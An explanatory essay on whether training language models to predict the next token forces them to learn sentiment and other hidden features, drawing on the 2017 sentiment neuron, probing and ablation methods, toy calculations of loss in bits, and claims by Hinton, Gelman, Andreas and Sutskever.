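# Does next-token prediction force language models to learn sentiment and other semantic features?

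## What does it mean to say that next-token prediction forces a model to learn sentiment?

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers train these models on very large collections of text, and the main stage of training aims only to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. Nobody labels the text as favourable, angry or frightened, yet researchers find this kind of information inside the trained models. In a well-known early example, OpenAI reported in April 2017 on a network it had trained only to predict the next character of Amazon product reviews. One number inside the network rose and fell with the review's sentiment, meaning how favourable it was.

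A common argument is that a model can't predict text really well without understanding it. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton says that in training a system to predict the next word well, "you're actually forcing it to understand". The statistician Andrew Gelman (2023) quotes this line and disputes it in *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding “glorified autocomplete”*. Part of the difficulty is that "forcing" can refer to claims of very different strength. Distinguishing them requires some knowledge of what training rewards and what can be measured inside a trained network.

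### What training rewards

A token is the unit of text that a model predicts. It may be a byte (roughly one character of English), a fragment of a word, or a whole word. Next-token prediction means training the model to assign high probability to each token, given all the tokens before it. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives a simplified example in which the text begins "So long and thanks for" and the model assigns probability 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". If the next token is "all", the model's score for that prediction depends only on the 0.44.

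The score is the negative logarithm of that probability. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits: a token scores 1 bit if the model gave it probability 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4, and 3 bits for 1/8. In the textbook's example, "all" scores about 1.2 bits, and "that" would have scored about 3.6. The average score per token over a body of text is the prediction loss, and lower is better. After each batch of text, the training procedure adjusts every weight in the network slightly in the direction that lowers this average.

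The bits measure the size of a compressed file. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) describes how arithmetic coding uses a model's probabilities to compress text into a file whose length is the tokens' total loss in bits, rounded up, plus one bit. Three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 have a total loss of 6 bits, so they take a 7-bit code. A model that predicts better therefore compresses better, and vice versa. The expected loss can't reach zero, because text is partly unpredictable. As *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) explains, it is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones, and that minimum is the entropy of the text.

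For a sense of scale: OpenAI's 2017 model reached 1.12 bits per byte. Spreading probability evenly over all 256 possible bytes would cost 8 bits, while 1.12 bits corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.46 on the correct byte. (Bits per byte and bits per word are not comparable, since the units differ in length.)

This formula has no term for sentiment. The loss depends only on the probabilities the network outputs, so two networks that give the same probabilities for every text have the same loss, even if they work differently inside. If training favours an internal record of sentiment, that is because the record improves the probabilities.

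### Where a network keeps what it has read

The 2017 model was a recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and carries a single vector, a list of numbers called the hidden state, from each step to the next. At every byte, the model updates this vector and computes probabilities for the next byte. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017), the paper behind OpenAI's announcement, describes the hidden state as an "online summary" of the text so far. The model's hidden state had 4,096 units. Information from the first line of a review can affect a prediction in the last line only if the hidden state retains it until then.

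Current large language models are mostly transformers, which keep a separate vector at every token position. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, call this vector the residual stream. It starts as a code for the token, and each layer of the network takes it as input and adds something back. Attention moves information between positions. It compares the vector at each position with those at all earlier positions, turns the comparisons into weights, and adds a weighted sum of information from the earlier positions to the current one. In the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", attention can give large weights to "chicken" and "road" when it updates the vector at "it".

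A recurrent network must carry a review's tone forward as it reads in order to use it in later predictions. A transformer could instead look back at the word "horrible" two paragraphs earlier when that word becomes useful, so it seems to benefit less from keeping a running estimate of tone.

### How researchers look inside

A neuron, or unit, is a single coordinate of a network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text). *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives the example of a neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 that receives the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results, and outputs 0.666. If the sum had been negative, this neuron would have output zero.

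A direction is a weighted combination of many neurons that together represent one feature, where a feature is any property of the text that can be read from the activations. Take an invented network with two neurons, A and B, and four reviews:

| Review | Neuron A | Neuron B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable, first | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Favourable, second | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Unfavourable, first | −3 | 1 | −2 |
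| Unfavourable, second | 1 | −3 | −2 |

No cut-off on A alone or B alone separates the favourable reviews from the unfavourable ones, but a cut-off on their sum separates them perfectly, so sentiment here is the direction that weights A and B equally. One way to find such a direction is to average the activations for the favourable texts and subtract the average for the unfavourable ones. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth et al., 2023) uses this method among others. In the invented network, the subtraction is (1, 1) minus (−1, −1), which gives (2, 2), a direction that correctly weights A and B equally.

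A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations to test whether a property can be read from them. Training the probe requires labelled examples, even though training the language model did not. An ordinary probe can combine all the neurons, while a sparse probe is limited to a few or even one, so researchers can use it to find single neurons that track a feature.

Ablation means removing a neuron, direction or component and watching what changes. Zero ablation sets its value to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over some body of text. Directional ablation removes only the part of the activations that lies along one direction. In the table, it turns both the first favourable review's (3, −1) and the second unfavourable review's (1, −3) into (2, −2), so later parts of the network can no longer distinguish the two reviews.

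The effect of ablation depends on what replaces the removed activations. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, point out that ablation can hurt a model both by removing information and by pushing activations outside their normal range. They ablated a random half of the attention neurons in OPT 1.3B, a language model from Meta. The share of tokens for which the model's top prediction was correct fell from 55% to about 42%, whether they set the activations to zero or to their mean. When they instead inserted activations that the model had produced on random characters, it fell to 26%. Some of the damage in any ablation experiment may therefore come from the replacement activations rather than the loss of information.

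Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from a different input to test whether the output changes to match that input. A researcher runs the model on "This movie was great", saves the activations, then runs it on "This movie was terrible" with one saved activation inserted. If the continuation turns favourable, the inserted activation carried sentiment information that affects the model's output. Patching can also replace only the activation's component along a single direction, leaving the rest unchanged.

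### Three claims inside one word

In its weakest sense, "prediction forces models to learn sentiment" means that some models trained on prediction did learn it. One well-examined network is enough to establish that, but it gives little evidence about why the feature appeared or whether a second training run would produce it again.

The incentive claim is the stronger claim that representing the feature lowers prediction loss, so training tends to produce it. Whether this happens depends on the text. Tracking sentiment doesn't help a model predict train timetables, for example. Radford and colleagues make the same point about their own result when they call it unrealistic to expect a model trained on books, with romance and fantasy the most common genres, to preserve the exact sentiment of a review. It also depends on how much the feature lowers the loss. A network has limited capacity and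 training, so it may not learn a feature that lowers the loss by a tiny fraction of a bit if other features lower it more.

The necessity claim is that every model that predicts well enough must represent the feature. Hinton makes this kind of claim about understanding when he says, "That's the only way." A single model that predicts equally well without the feature would refute the necessity claim but not the incentive claim. A model can predict English fairly well from spelling and common phrases, so anyone who asserts necessity has to define "well enough" by stating what loss no model can reach without the feature.

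Gelman objects to Hinton's phrase "the only way". He says that much of his useful talk in research meetings comes from association. A colleague's problem reminds him of an old one, and he answers without thinking hard. By his account, he does a lot with only shallow understanding. One statistician's introspection cannot settle what a neural network computes, but Gelman does identify the missing step in Hinton's argument. Someone has to show that no shallower method reaches the same accuracy, and Hinton only asserts this in the quoted passage. Sentiment is easier to test than "understanding" because people largely agree on whether a review is favourable, and a researcher can check a network against their labels.

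### Readable, used, localised

Saying that a particular model contains sentiment could mean that a probe can read sentiment out of the model, that the model uses it to make predictions, or that the model represents it in one place.

Calling a feature "readable" is meaningless unless we restrict the classifier that reads it. *Conditional probing* (2021) notes that a code assigning every distinct sentence its own integer carries exactly as much information about any property as the sentence does, although the integer is useless in practice. A sufficiently powerful classifier could recover sentiment from this code by memorising each integer's label. The interesting finding is therefore that a simple probe, such as a weighted sum with a cut-off, can read the feature.

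Suppose the later layers of the invented network give A and B a weight of zero. A probe on A + B still sorts all four reviews correctly, but deleting both neurons would not change any prediction, because the network does not use the sentiment information they carry. This also happens in real networks. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports controlled tests on synthetic data in which probes recovered a property with high accuracy even though the task did not require it. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) calls extractability "a necessary, but not sufficient, condition" for use, since a model cannot use information that its activations lack. It also warns that a probe may find a different encoding from the one the model uses.

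Suppose instead that the later layers raise the probability of "recommended" when A + B is positive. Sentiment is now readable and used, but neither neuron represents it alone. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2022), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, distinguish "focused" neurons, which each learn a single concept, from "group" neurons, such as A and B, which represent one only in combination. Tigges and colleagues found something similar in real transformers. Removing the sentiment direction eliminated 76% of a model's above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews, yet the directions they found were spread over many coordinates. Ablating one neuron can then be misleading. In our example, setting A to zero leaves the sums −1, 3, 1 and −3, so the network gets two of the four reviews wrong, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that A is the sentiment neuron.

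Finally, rebuild the network so that one neuron, C, directly holds the value of A + B, and let the later layers read C. Sentiment is localised. Every predicted probability is the same as before, and so is the loss. An appeal to prediction loss alone therefore cannot explain why a feature would end up in a single neuron; something about the architecture or the training procedure has to do that work. (A lone neuron can also track a feature that the later layers ignore, so localisation is no proof of use.)

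In OpenAI's 2017 announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*, its researchers wrote that they believed the effect to be "a general property of certain large neural networks" trained to predict the next step. This is a conjecture about how often the effect occurs, hedged by "certain", and not a claim that it must occur. In the paper, Radford and colleagues are more cautious, calling it "an open question why our model recovers the concept of sentiment" in such a precise and separable form. Their first guess is that the arithmetic of their recurrent network, which acts on each unit separately, may encourage features to line up with single units, which would explain the localisation. Their second is that sentiment probably has strong predictive value in reviews. This is the incentive claim, and it implies that a model able to track a review's tone should need fewer bits to encode the words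 that follow.

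## Why would predicting a review require tracking its sentiment?

A buyer who hates a new kettle writes a different review from one who loves it, and the difference runs through the whole text, from the adjectives to the advice at the end. The argument that prediction rewards tracking sentiment starts from this fact and has three steps:

1. The reviewer has an attitude to the product. The model never observes it directly, but it changes the probabilities of many words in the review.
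2. The words so far are therefore evidence about the attitude.
3. So the best possible probabilities for later words depend on how strongly the words so far point to one attitude or the other.

Hardly anyone would dispute that attitude affects wording, and we have measurements of how much evidence the words carry. Lipton, Vikram and McAuley (2015), in *Generative Concatenative Nets Jointly Learn to Write and Classify Reviews*, tested classifiers on 1,000 beer reviews, half of them rated above 4 stars and half below 2. An ordinary classifier working from weighted counts of words and short phrases sorted 917 of them correctly. (These are extreme reviews. Three-star reviews would be harder.)

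The last step uses probability theory. Chedid (2026) sets out the standard procedure, Bayesian updating, in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*. A predictor starts with a probability for each hypothesis, here "favourable" and "unfavourable". After each word, it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability of that word under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so they add up to one. To predict the next word, it averages the word probabilities under the two hypotheses, weighted by the hypotheses' current probabilities. If the text comes from a known mix of attitudes, no other method has a lower expected loss.

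### A review with ten opinion words

Suppose an invented review is favourable with probability 1/2 and unfavourable otherwise. It has ten slots for opinion words, each filled with either "great" or "awful". The probability of "great" in each slot is 0.9 if the review is favourable and 0.1 if it is unfavourable. Given the sentiment, the slots are independent of each other. We ignore all other words.

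The first of three predictors, the memoryless one, ignores earlier slots. "Great" fills half the slots across all reviews, so this predictor does best by always giving "great" a probability of 1/2. Its total loss over ten slots is 10 bits.

The informed predictor receives the true sentiment in advance. It assigns probability 0.9 to the more likely word, so its loss is 0.15 bits when that word appears and 3.32 bits when the other one does. The average loss is 0.47 bits per slot, or 4.69 bits for ten slots.

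The tracking predictor starts with no information about the sentiment and updates after each word. Its loss on the first slot is 1 bit. If that slot holds "great", the probability that the review is favourable rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The probability of "great" in the next slot is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the average loss on that slot is 0.68 bits. After a second "great", the review is favourable with probability 81/82, and the probability of a third "great" is 0.89. If the second word is "awful" instead, the probability that the review is favourable returns to 0.5. Only the difference between the counts of "great" and "awful" matters. When "great" leads by *d*, the odds that the review is favourable are 9ᵈ to 1.

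Over ten slots the tracking predictor's average total is 5.69 bits. Here is how the totals change with the number of slots:

| Slots | Memoryless | Tracking | Informed | Saved by tracking | Saved further by the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.68 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 3.30 | 2.34 | 1.70 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 5.69 | 4.69 | 4.31 | 1.00 |
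| 100 | 100.00 | 47.90 | 46.90 | 52.10 | 1.00 |

The saving from tracking keeps growing. The further saving from the label stops at 1 bit.

### Why the label saves at most one bit

The limit doesn't depend on the numbers in the toy example. The product of the tracking predictor's probabilities for every word in a review is the average of the whole review's probability if it is favourable and its probability if it is unfavourable. The informed predictor uses whichever of these two probabilities is correct. An average of two non-negative numbers is at least half of either one, so the tracking predictor gives the review at least half the probability that the informed predictor does. Halving a probability adds exactly 1 bit of loss, so the tracking predictor's total loss on the review is at most 1 bit higher.

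This holds for every review, however long it is and however complicated the language. Chedid describes the same step for much larger sets of hypotheses. If a predictor assigns every text at least a fixed fraction *c* of its true probability, its total excess loss can't exceed log₂(1/*c*) bits, even over an infinitely long text.

The average limit is lower when the labels aren't equally likely at the start. If 80% of reviews were favourable, the label would save at most 0.72 bits on average. A finer label can save more, up to 2.32 bits for five equally common star ratings.

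More generally, suppose that a review has *n* slots, independent once the sentiment is fixed, and that each slot alone carries *i* bits of information about the sentiment. Then tracking the sentiment saves at least *n* × *i* − 1 bits compared with ignoring the earlier slots, so the guaranteed saving grows with the length of the review. In the toy example *i* is 0.53, so a hundred slots save at least 52 bits. The subtracted bit is roughly the extra loss from having to infer the sentiment from the text, which the predictor only has to do once.

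The incentive to learn sentiment is the gap between the memoryless predictor and the tracking predictor, which can be large. This differs from the gap between the tracking predictor and the informed one, which is always tiny and measures how much a label would still help a predictor that already tracks sentiment well.

### How much of a real review is at stake

Radford and colleagues report that they trained their 2017 sentiment-neuron model on over 82 million Amazon reviews, totalling over 38 billion bytes. That is an average of about 463 bytes per review, which take about 519 bits to encode at the model's 1.12 bits per byte. A label of "favourable" or "unfavourable" carries at most one bit, so a model that used it ideally would lower its loss by at most 0.2%, from 1.12 to about 1.118 bits per byte.

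The saving from tracking sentiment in these reviews is much less certain. If an average review had ten slots as informative as the toy example's, tracking would save 4.3 bits, or 0.8% of the total. The true figure could be several times higher or lower, because real opinion words have many more than two alternatives and vary in strength, and a reviewer who likes the word "awesome" will repeat it out of habit. Still, on almost any reasonable guess, sentiment accounts for a small part of the loss, and far more of the bits go to spelling, grammar and the subject of the review.

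Even a small reduction in loss can lead a network to learn sentiment. The reduction is available in nearly every review and comes from the same few hundred opinion words, so millions of examples push the network in a consistent direction. But sentiment competes with everything else the network could learn, and nothing so far rules out a network that stays within 1% of the best possible loss without tracking sentiment at all.

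### What happens when researchers supply the rating

If sentiment helps predict a review, we might be able to measure how much by giving a model the review's rating and seeing how far its loss falls. Two groups have run experiments like this, though both were mainly trying to generate reviews with chosen properties.

Lipton and colleagues trained character-level recurrent networks on reviews from BeerAdvocate, a site where users rate beers. One network received only the text. Others also received the star rating, the beer's identity or the reviewer's identity with every character. Lipton and colleagues reported perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits per character. The median perplexity across reviews was 2.22 with text alone, 2.17 with the beer, 2.07 with the rating and 2.03 with the reviewer.

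The drop from 2.22 to 2.07 is a drop from 1.15 to 1.05 bits per character. This is suspiciously large, so it may support the argument less than it appears to. Even a rating scale from 1.0 to 5.0 in steps of a tenth of a star carries at most 5.4 bits per review, and a saving of 0.1 bits per character would exceed that after about 53 characters. The information in the rating therefore can't explain such a gain over a network that already tracked the rating ideally. Perhaps the text-only network tracked it badly. Some of the improvement may also come from additional training, because the researchers initialised the rating network with the text-only network's finished weights and then trained it further.

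The mean perplexities are even harder to interpret. Adding the rating as an input lowered the mean from 4.23 to 2.94, but adding the beer's identity instead raised it to 4.48, even though extra information can't make an ideal predictor worse. Lipton and colleagues warn that a few outlying reviews can dominate the mean.

The gains are smaller in the other experiment. Ficler and Goldberg (2017), in *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation*, collected about a million film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and split them into 2.8 million sentences. They trained a recurrent network that received six attributes of each sentence: sentiment, theme, length, whether a professional wrote it, whether it was in a personal voice, and whether it was descriptive. Perplexity on the test sentences was 24.4 without the attributes and 23.3 with all six, a reduction of 0.07 bits per token.

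They then gave the network a false value for one attribute at a time. Perplexity rose from 23.3 to 27.5 when the false value was for personal voice, to 27.2 for descriptiveness, and to 25 for professional style. False sentiment raised it the least, to 24.3.

The way Ficler and Goldberg labelled sentences means their results don't show that sentiment matters least. They called a sentence "personal" if it contained "I" or "my", and "descriptive" if at least 35% of its words were adjectives, so these labels practically reveal some of the words. For sentiment, they gave each sentence the score of the whole review, so a complaint about the ending in a four-star review counts as positive, a flaw they acknowledge.

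Giving a predictor a false label also measures something different from withholding the label, because the extra loss from a false label isn't limited to 1 bit. In the toy review, a predictor that relies on the wrong sentiment has a loss of 3 bits per slot, or 30 bits over ten slots, compared with 10 bits in total for a predictor that ignores sentiment.

More fundamentally, both experiments compare a model that has the label with a model that can work out the sentiment for itself. The gap between them would be small if the unlabelled model tracked sentiment almost perfectly, but also if sentiment were useless for prediction. Measuring the incentive to track sentiment directly would require a model that can't carry sentiment forward but is otherwise just as good, and neither study includes one.

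### Getting the same bits in other ways

The argument shows that the best predictions vary with the evidence about sentiment. This doesn't by itself mean that a network must represent sentiment, since that inference could fail in several ways.

A network might predict the words of a review by linking them directly to earlier words, without forming a general estimate of the reviewer's attitude. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026) describes two ways a statistician can model a document. Either certain words make other words more likely much later in the text, or each document has a hidden context that affects all of its words. The hidden context is therefore the statistician's modeling choice. A network could learn that "awful" makes "refund" more likely, that "broke" makes "avoid" more likely, and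 so on through thousands of pairs.

I think the best reason to expect a network to track sentiment is that a shared sentiment score takes fewer weights and examples to learn than separate word associations. Linking 200 earlier opinion words to 200 later ones takes 40,000 associations. A network with a shared score needs about 400 numbers, one for how much each earlier word moves the score and one for how much the score moves each later word's probability. It can also generalise from a handful of examples. If it learns from them that "shoddy" lowers the score, its predictions for all the later words adjust at once. This favours a shared score when weights and data are limited, but a network with enough of both could reach the same loss with separate associations.

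A model can also predict opinion words from cues that correlate with sentiment, such as a generous reviewer or a bad product, before it has read any opinion words in the review. In the beer experiment, the reviewer's identity improved prediction more than the rating did, although identity also reveals a lot about format and style.

The toy example also assumes that a review has one attitude throughout, but real reviews can change tone. In a review quoted by Radford and colleagues, the reviewer calls Sean Connery one of the all-time greats and then says that the film could be his worst. Their sentiment unit followed the local sentiment of the passage, as we should expect if the tone of the next few phrases is what the model benefits from tracking. Recent evidence should then count for more than old evidence, and a single label for the whole review is only a rough approximation of that tone.

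### Remembering and rereading

A recurrent network can use earlier words only through its hidden state, and a running estimate of the review's tone takes up much less of that state than the opinion words themselves would.

Lipton and colleagues gave their network the rating at every character so that it would not have to memorise it. If they had supplied the rating only once, at the start, the network would have had to preserve it for hundreds of steps. Similarly, a network is under no pressure to memorise any other information that stays available in its input.

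A transformer can attend to earlier text, so it can estimate a review's sentiment afresh from the opinion words whenever the next word depends on it. It doesn't have to maintain that estimate while it processes a neutral sentence about delivery times.

By this argument, a recurrent network that predicts reviews well should have some record of tone nearly all the time, while a transformer should have one mainly where an opinion word is likely to come next. Tigges and colleagues found a transformer that gathers sentiment at commas, which is more than the argument requires. It might do this because storing a summary avoids recomputing the sentiment later, but that would explain why the summary is efficient rather than why prediction requires it.

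In the toy example, at least, the output still contains an estimate of the review's sentiment even if the network rereads the text. The ideal probability of "great" is different for every value of *d*, the lead of "great" over "awful", so anyone who sees that probability can calculate the odds that the review is favourable. Low loss therefore requires the output to reveal these odds at each slot, but it doesn't determine how or when the network computes them.

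### Why short contexts put "good" next to "bad"

An older method of learning from text shows how much the argument depends on having enough context. Before large language models, researchers often represented each word with a single vector and trained these vectors to predict which words occur within a few places of each other. Words with similar neighbours end up with similar vectors. This works well for finding related words, but it also often puts "good" close to "bad", which is a well-known defect.

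Kong and colleagues illustrate the reason with the phrase "Yesterday, the weather was", which could continue with "nice" or "bad" but hardly with "cat". The model can infer from the nearby words that an adjective suitable for weather comes next, but not whether it will be positive or negative.

We can see the same thing in the toy review. Suppose every opinion word sits in the same neutral frame, such as "it was … and", and we train vectors with a window that covers only the frame. "Great" and "awful" then have exactly the same neighbours, so training can't distinguish them. If we widen the window to include the next opinion slot, the two words separate, because "great" appears beside another "great" 82% of the time, while "awful" appears beside "great" only 18% of the time.

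The narrow-window method is a counterexample to the broad claim that predicting words forces a model to learn sentiment. It learns by prediction, but sentiment makes little difference to its task because the evidence of sentiment and the word to be predicted rarely fall inside the same window. A probe may still recover some sentiment from vectors that put "good" near "bad", since two vectors can be close overall and still differ consistently along one direction. The argument that prediction requires tracking sentiment still holds for a model that reads whole reviews, because it has the longer context.

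### From reviewers to authors in general

The same reasoning should apply to any hidden property of a writer that affects many words, not just sentiment. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) develops this into a general view of what language models learn. He claims that current models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, and that these representations then affect the models' predictions.

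Andreas illustrates the view with an artificial encyclopedia. Some of its writers believe a set of propositions A, others a different set B, and others everything in both. Each article has one writer and lists ten propositions that the writer believes. Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 such articles without telling it who wrote what. The encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, but knowing which kind of writer wrote an article helps predict its next proposition.

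A linear probe on the network's hidden state at the fifth token identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy on new articles. Perfect accuracy was impossible, because an author who believes everything may happen to begin with five propositions from the same set. If A and B are equally large and don't overlap (Andreas says only that they differ), this happens in 1 of every 16 articles by such authors, and the highest possible accuracy is 97.9%. On that assumption, the network had retained practically all the available evidence about each article's author.

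Andreas then set the network's initial hidden state to the average state for articles by A-type authors. The network generated articles consistent with A-type beliefs 89% of the time. The hidden state therefore affected what the network wrote, as his second claim requires.

The encyclopedia is a very favourable case, since there's almost nothing to learn about an article except who wrote it. Andreas treats product reviews as the clearest natural counterpart, because they are many short texts by people who disagree with each other but whose own views are mostly consistent. His evidence beyond reviews is weaker. He cites an experiment on questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. A language model answered about 38% of them truthfully with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and under 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy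 theories. This is consistent with the model inferring what sort of author is writing, but also with it having learned which phrases tend to occur in reliable texts, without representing an author's goals.

He also says the inference can fail. Learning hidden variables from unlabelled data is difficult, and decades of work on learning grammars this way show that training often produces the wrong ones. A person's beliefs and goals are much too large to fit in a short context. Planning how to achieve a goal may also take more computation per token than a network with a fixed number of layers can perform. These difficulties are why he includes "sometimes" in his claim, since a property may be useful for prediction but too hard for a given model to find.

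Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of the 2017 sentiment paper and a co-founder of OpenAI, told NVIDIA's Jensen Huang that the team discovered that a neuron for sentiment will appear "if you predict the next character well enough" (transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). This claim goes further than the experiment, which covered one network, and the argument, which gives no reason for a network to keep its sentiment estimate in a single neuron.

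Sutskever bases his argument on compression: to compress data really well, "you must extract all the hidden secrets which exist in it". This is close to true for perfect compression, provided that the secrets affect the data. For real models, it also matters how many bits knowing each secret saves. In a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever extended the point to people's thoughts, feelings and ideas, all of which, he said, could be deduced from next-token prediction. Some of these shape nearly every sentence a person writes, but a model could miss others and predict almost as well, because they may change only a word or two in a lifetime of text.

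He made a more modest case at Stanford in April 2023, in Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI [Entire Talk]* (2023). He said that understanding in a network is hard to define, but prediction error is easy to measure and reduce, so developers who want understanding optimise prediction. On this account, prediction is a practical substitute for understanding, and how good a substitute it is remains open. In November 2025, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *We’re moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". This is compatible with the incentive argument, but it is a reason not to assume that a model with low loss has learned the process behind the text as a person would.

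In the conversation with Huang, Sutskever illustrates his view with a detective novel. On the last page the detective names the criminal, and the model has to predict that name. This prediction calls for understanding, but the incentive to get it right is small. Suppose the novel has 500,000 characters and the model's loss averages 1.12 bits per character, or 560,000 bits in total. If there are eight equally likely suspects, solving the mystery reduces the loss on the name by 3 bits.

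## What did the 2017 sentiment neuron show, and is sentiment stored in that one neuron?

A buyer's opinion of a product affects most sentences of a review. If prediction rewards any feature strongly enough for a network to learn it, sentiment in reviews is therefore a good candidate, and Radford and colleagues chose their training text with this in mind. Sentence encoders that earlier researchers had trained on a corpus of books did poorly on reviews of consumer goods, and Radford and colleagues suspected a mismatch between the two kinds of text. They wanted a good representation of sentiment, so they trained on Amazon product reviews. Their experiment tests whether prediction can produce a sentiment feature under favourable conditions, but it provides little evidence about how often this happens with ordinary text.

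Radford and colleagues used a multiplicative LSTM with one layer of 4,096 units. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network whose units have gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at every byte. One gate sets how much of its old value a unit keeps, and another sets how much new information it takes in. In the multiplicative version, the current byte also changes how the previous hidden state affects the next one. They preferred this version because it learned faster in their trials.

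Training took one pass through the 82 million reviews and about a month on four graphics processors. With a single pass and only about one weight per review, the network had little room to memorise reviews. The training procedure calculated weight adjustments over stretches of 256 bytes, roughly half an average review, although the hidden state carried over from each stretch to the next. Training therefore didn't directly reinforce retaining an opinion for longer than 256 bytes. Over longer spans, the network could benefit only from a general tendency to retain the tone.

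### How a penalty on weights exposed the unit

Radford and colleagues wanted to know how useful the whole hidden state was for classifying text; they weren't looking for a single neuron. They fed in labelled sentences, recorded the final values of all 4,096 units (scaled to lie between −1 and 1), and trained a logistic regression on them without changing the language model's weights. This probe converts a weighted sum of the units' values into a probability that the sentence is favourable.

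They also gave the classifier an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Suppose that unit C is 1 for favourable reviews and −1 for unfavourable ones, that units D and E are each 0.5 for favourable reviews and −0.5 for unfavourable ones, and that the classifier should output 1 or −1 to match. It can put a weight of 1 on C, for a penalty of 1, or a weight of 1 on each of D and E, for a penalty of 2. Using C alone gives the smallest L1 penalty. The more common L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights, and it is smallest when the classifier uses all three units, with a weight of 2/3 on C and 1/3 on each of D and E. That gives an L2 penalty of 2/3, compared with 1 for C alone.

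The L1 classifier used surprisingly few units. When Radford and colleagues looked at each unit's contribution, a single one stood out across multiple datasets. But the example shows why this alone proves little about where the sentiment is stored. D and E together carry it perfectly well, but the L1 classifier ignores them because using C incurs a smaller L1 penalty.

### One number against 4,096

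Using all the units, the classifier scored 91.8% on the binary version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews that people labelled as favourable or unfavourable. The previous best was 90.2%, from an ensemble of 30 models. On the finer-grained version, the classifier scored 52.9%, just below the record of 53.6%.

The small number of labels the classifier needed is more telling. OpenAI reported that 11 labelled sentences were enough to match an established neural network trained on 6,920. Fitting 4,096 weights from 11 examples works well only if the property is very easy to read, so training the model to predict text had evidently made sentiment accessible.

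Radford and colleagues then tested the unit on full-length film reviews from IMDB. Its values at the end of the reviews formed two clusters, one mostly from favourable reviews and the other mostly from unfavourable ones. Applying a cut-off to this value alone classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. A strong older method, trained directly on labelled reviews using phrases of up to three words, had reached 91.87%, and the best system at the time had reached 94.09%.

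*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* concluded from the gap of 0.58 percentage points that a single number held "almost all information the model retains" about sentiment. But the gap shows only that the other 4,095 units add little for a classifier that already has the sentiment unit. This could be because they contain no information about sentiment or because they duplicate what the sentiment unit contains.

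OpenAI's announcement contains a hint that other units may also have stored sentiment. The sentiment neuron's value moved sharply at words such as "best" and "horrendous", but it also moved a lot at the ends of sentences. In a sentence containing "got lost in the film", the value fell after "lost" and fell further at the end, although "in the film" is neutral. A full stop is the same byte after praise and after a complaint, so the direction of the second fall must have come from the model's hidden state. Either the full stop amplified the value the neuron already had, or other units were holding evidence about the sentence until it ended.

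### Writing with the unit held fixed

Radford and colleagues tested whether the language model uses the unit by having the model generate reviews while they held the unit at +1 or −1 at every step. With the unit at +1, it wrote sentences such as "Best hammock ever!" With the unit at −1, it wrote complaints, including one about a blank package and the phrase "A waste of time and money."

This test is the paper's best evidence that sentiment matters to the model's predictions, because generated text is sampled from those predictions. If the later computation ignored the unit, overwriting it would have had no effect. The test shows that an imposed value can steer the output, but it doesn't measure how much the model relies on the unit when it reads a real review. The imposed values, +1 and −1, are also the ends of the unit's range, and ordinary text may rarely hold it at either end for a whole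 review.

Control over the sentiment of the generated text was also imperfect. One of the published negative samples begins "Great little item", and in a later version of the paper Radford and colleagues acknowledge that the negative reviews sometimes contain positive sentences. They suggest this may be because the training text has more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. They published a handful of samples for each setting and didn't report how often the text matched the intended sentiment.

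OpenAI released the model's weights, so other people could repeat the test. In *Sentiment Neuron*, a May 2017 blog post, Chada fixed the sentiment unit, number 2388, at a positive value and prompted the model with "I can't". One sample continued with "wait to try the other flavors". Another continued with "believe I bought this book", which is at best ambiguous. Chada also found that fixing a different unit, number 801, at −1 produced a rave about the greatest film ever. One sample is weak evidence, but it suggests that unit 2388 might not be the only one that affects the tone of the output.

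### Restaurants and sea turtles

Accuracy levelled off on Yelp business reviews. Radford and colleagues had 598,000 labelled examples, far more than in their other datasets, but increasing the training data ten-thousandfold raised accuracy by little more than one percentage point, to 95.22%. A linear classifier that counted the 500,000 most frequent phrases of up to five words did slightly better, at 95.64%.

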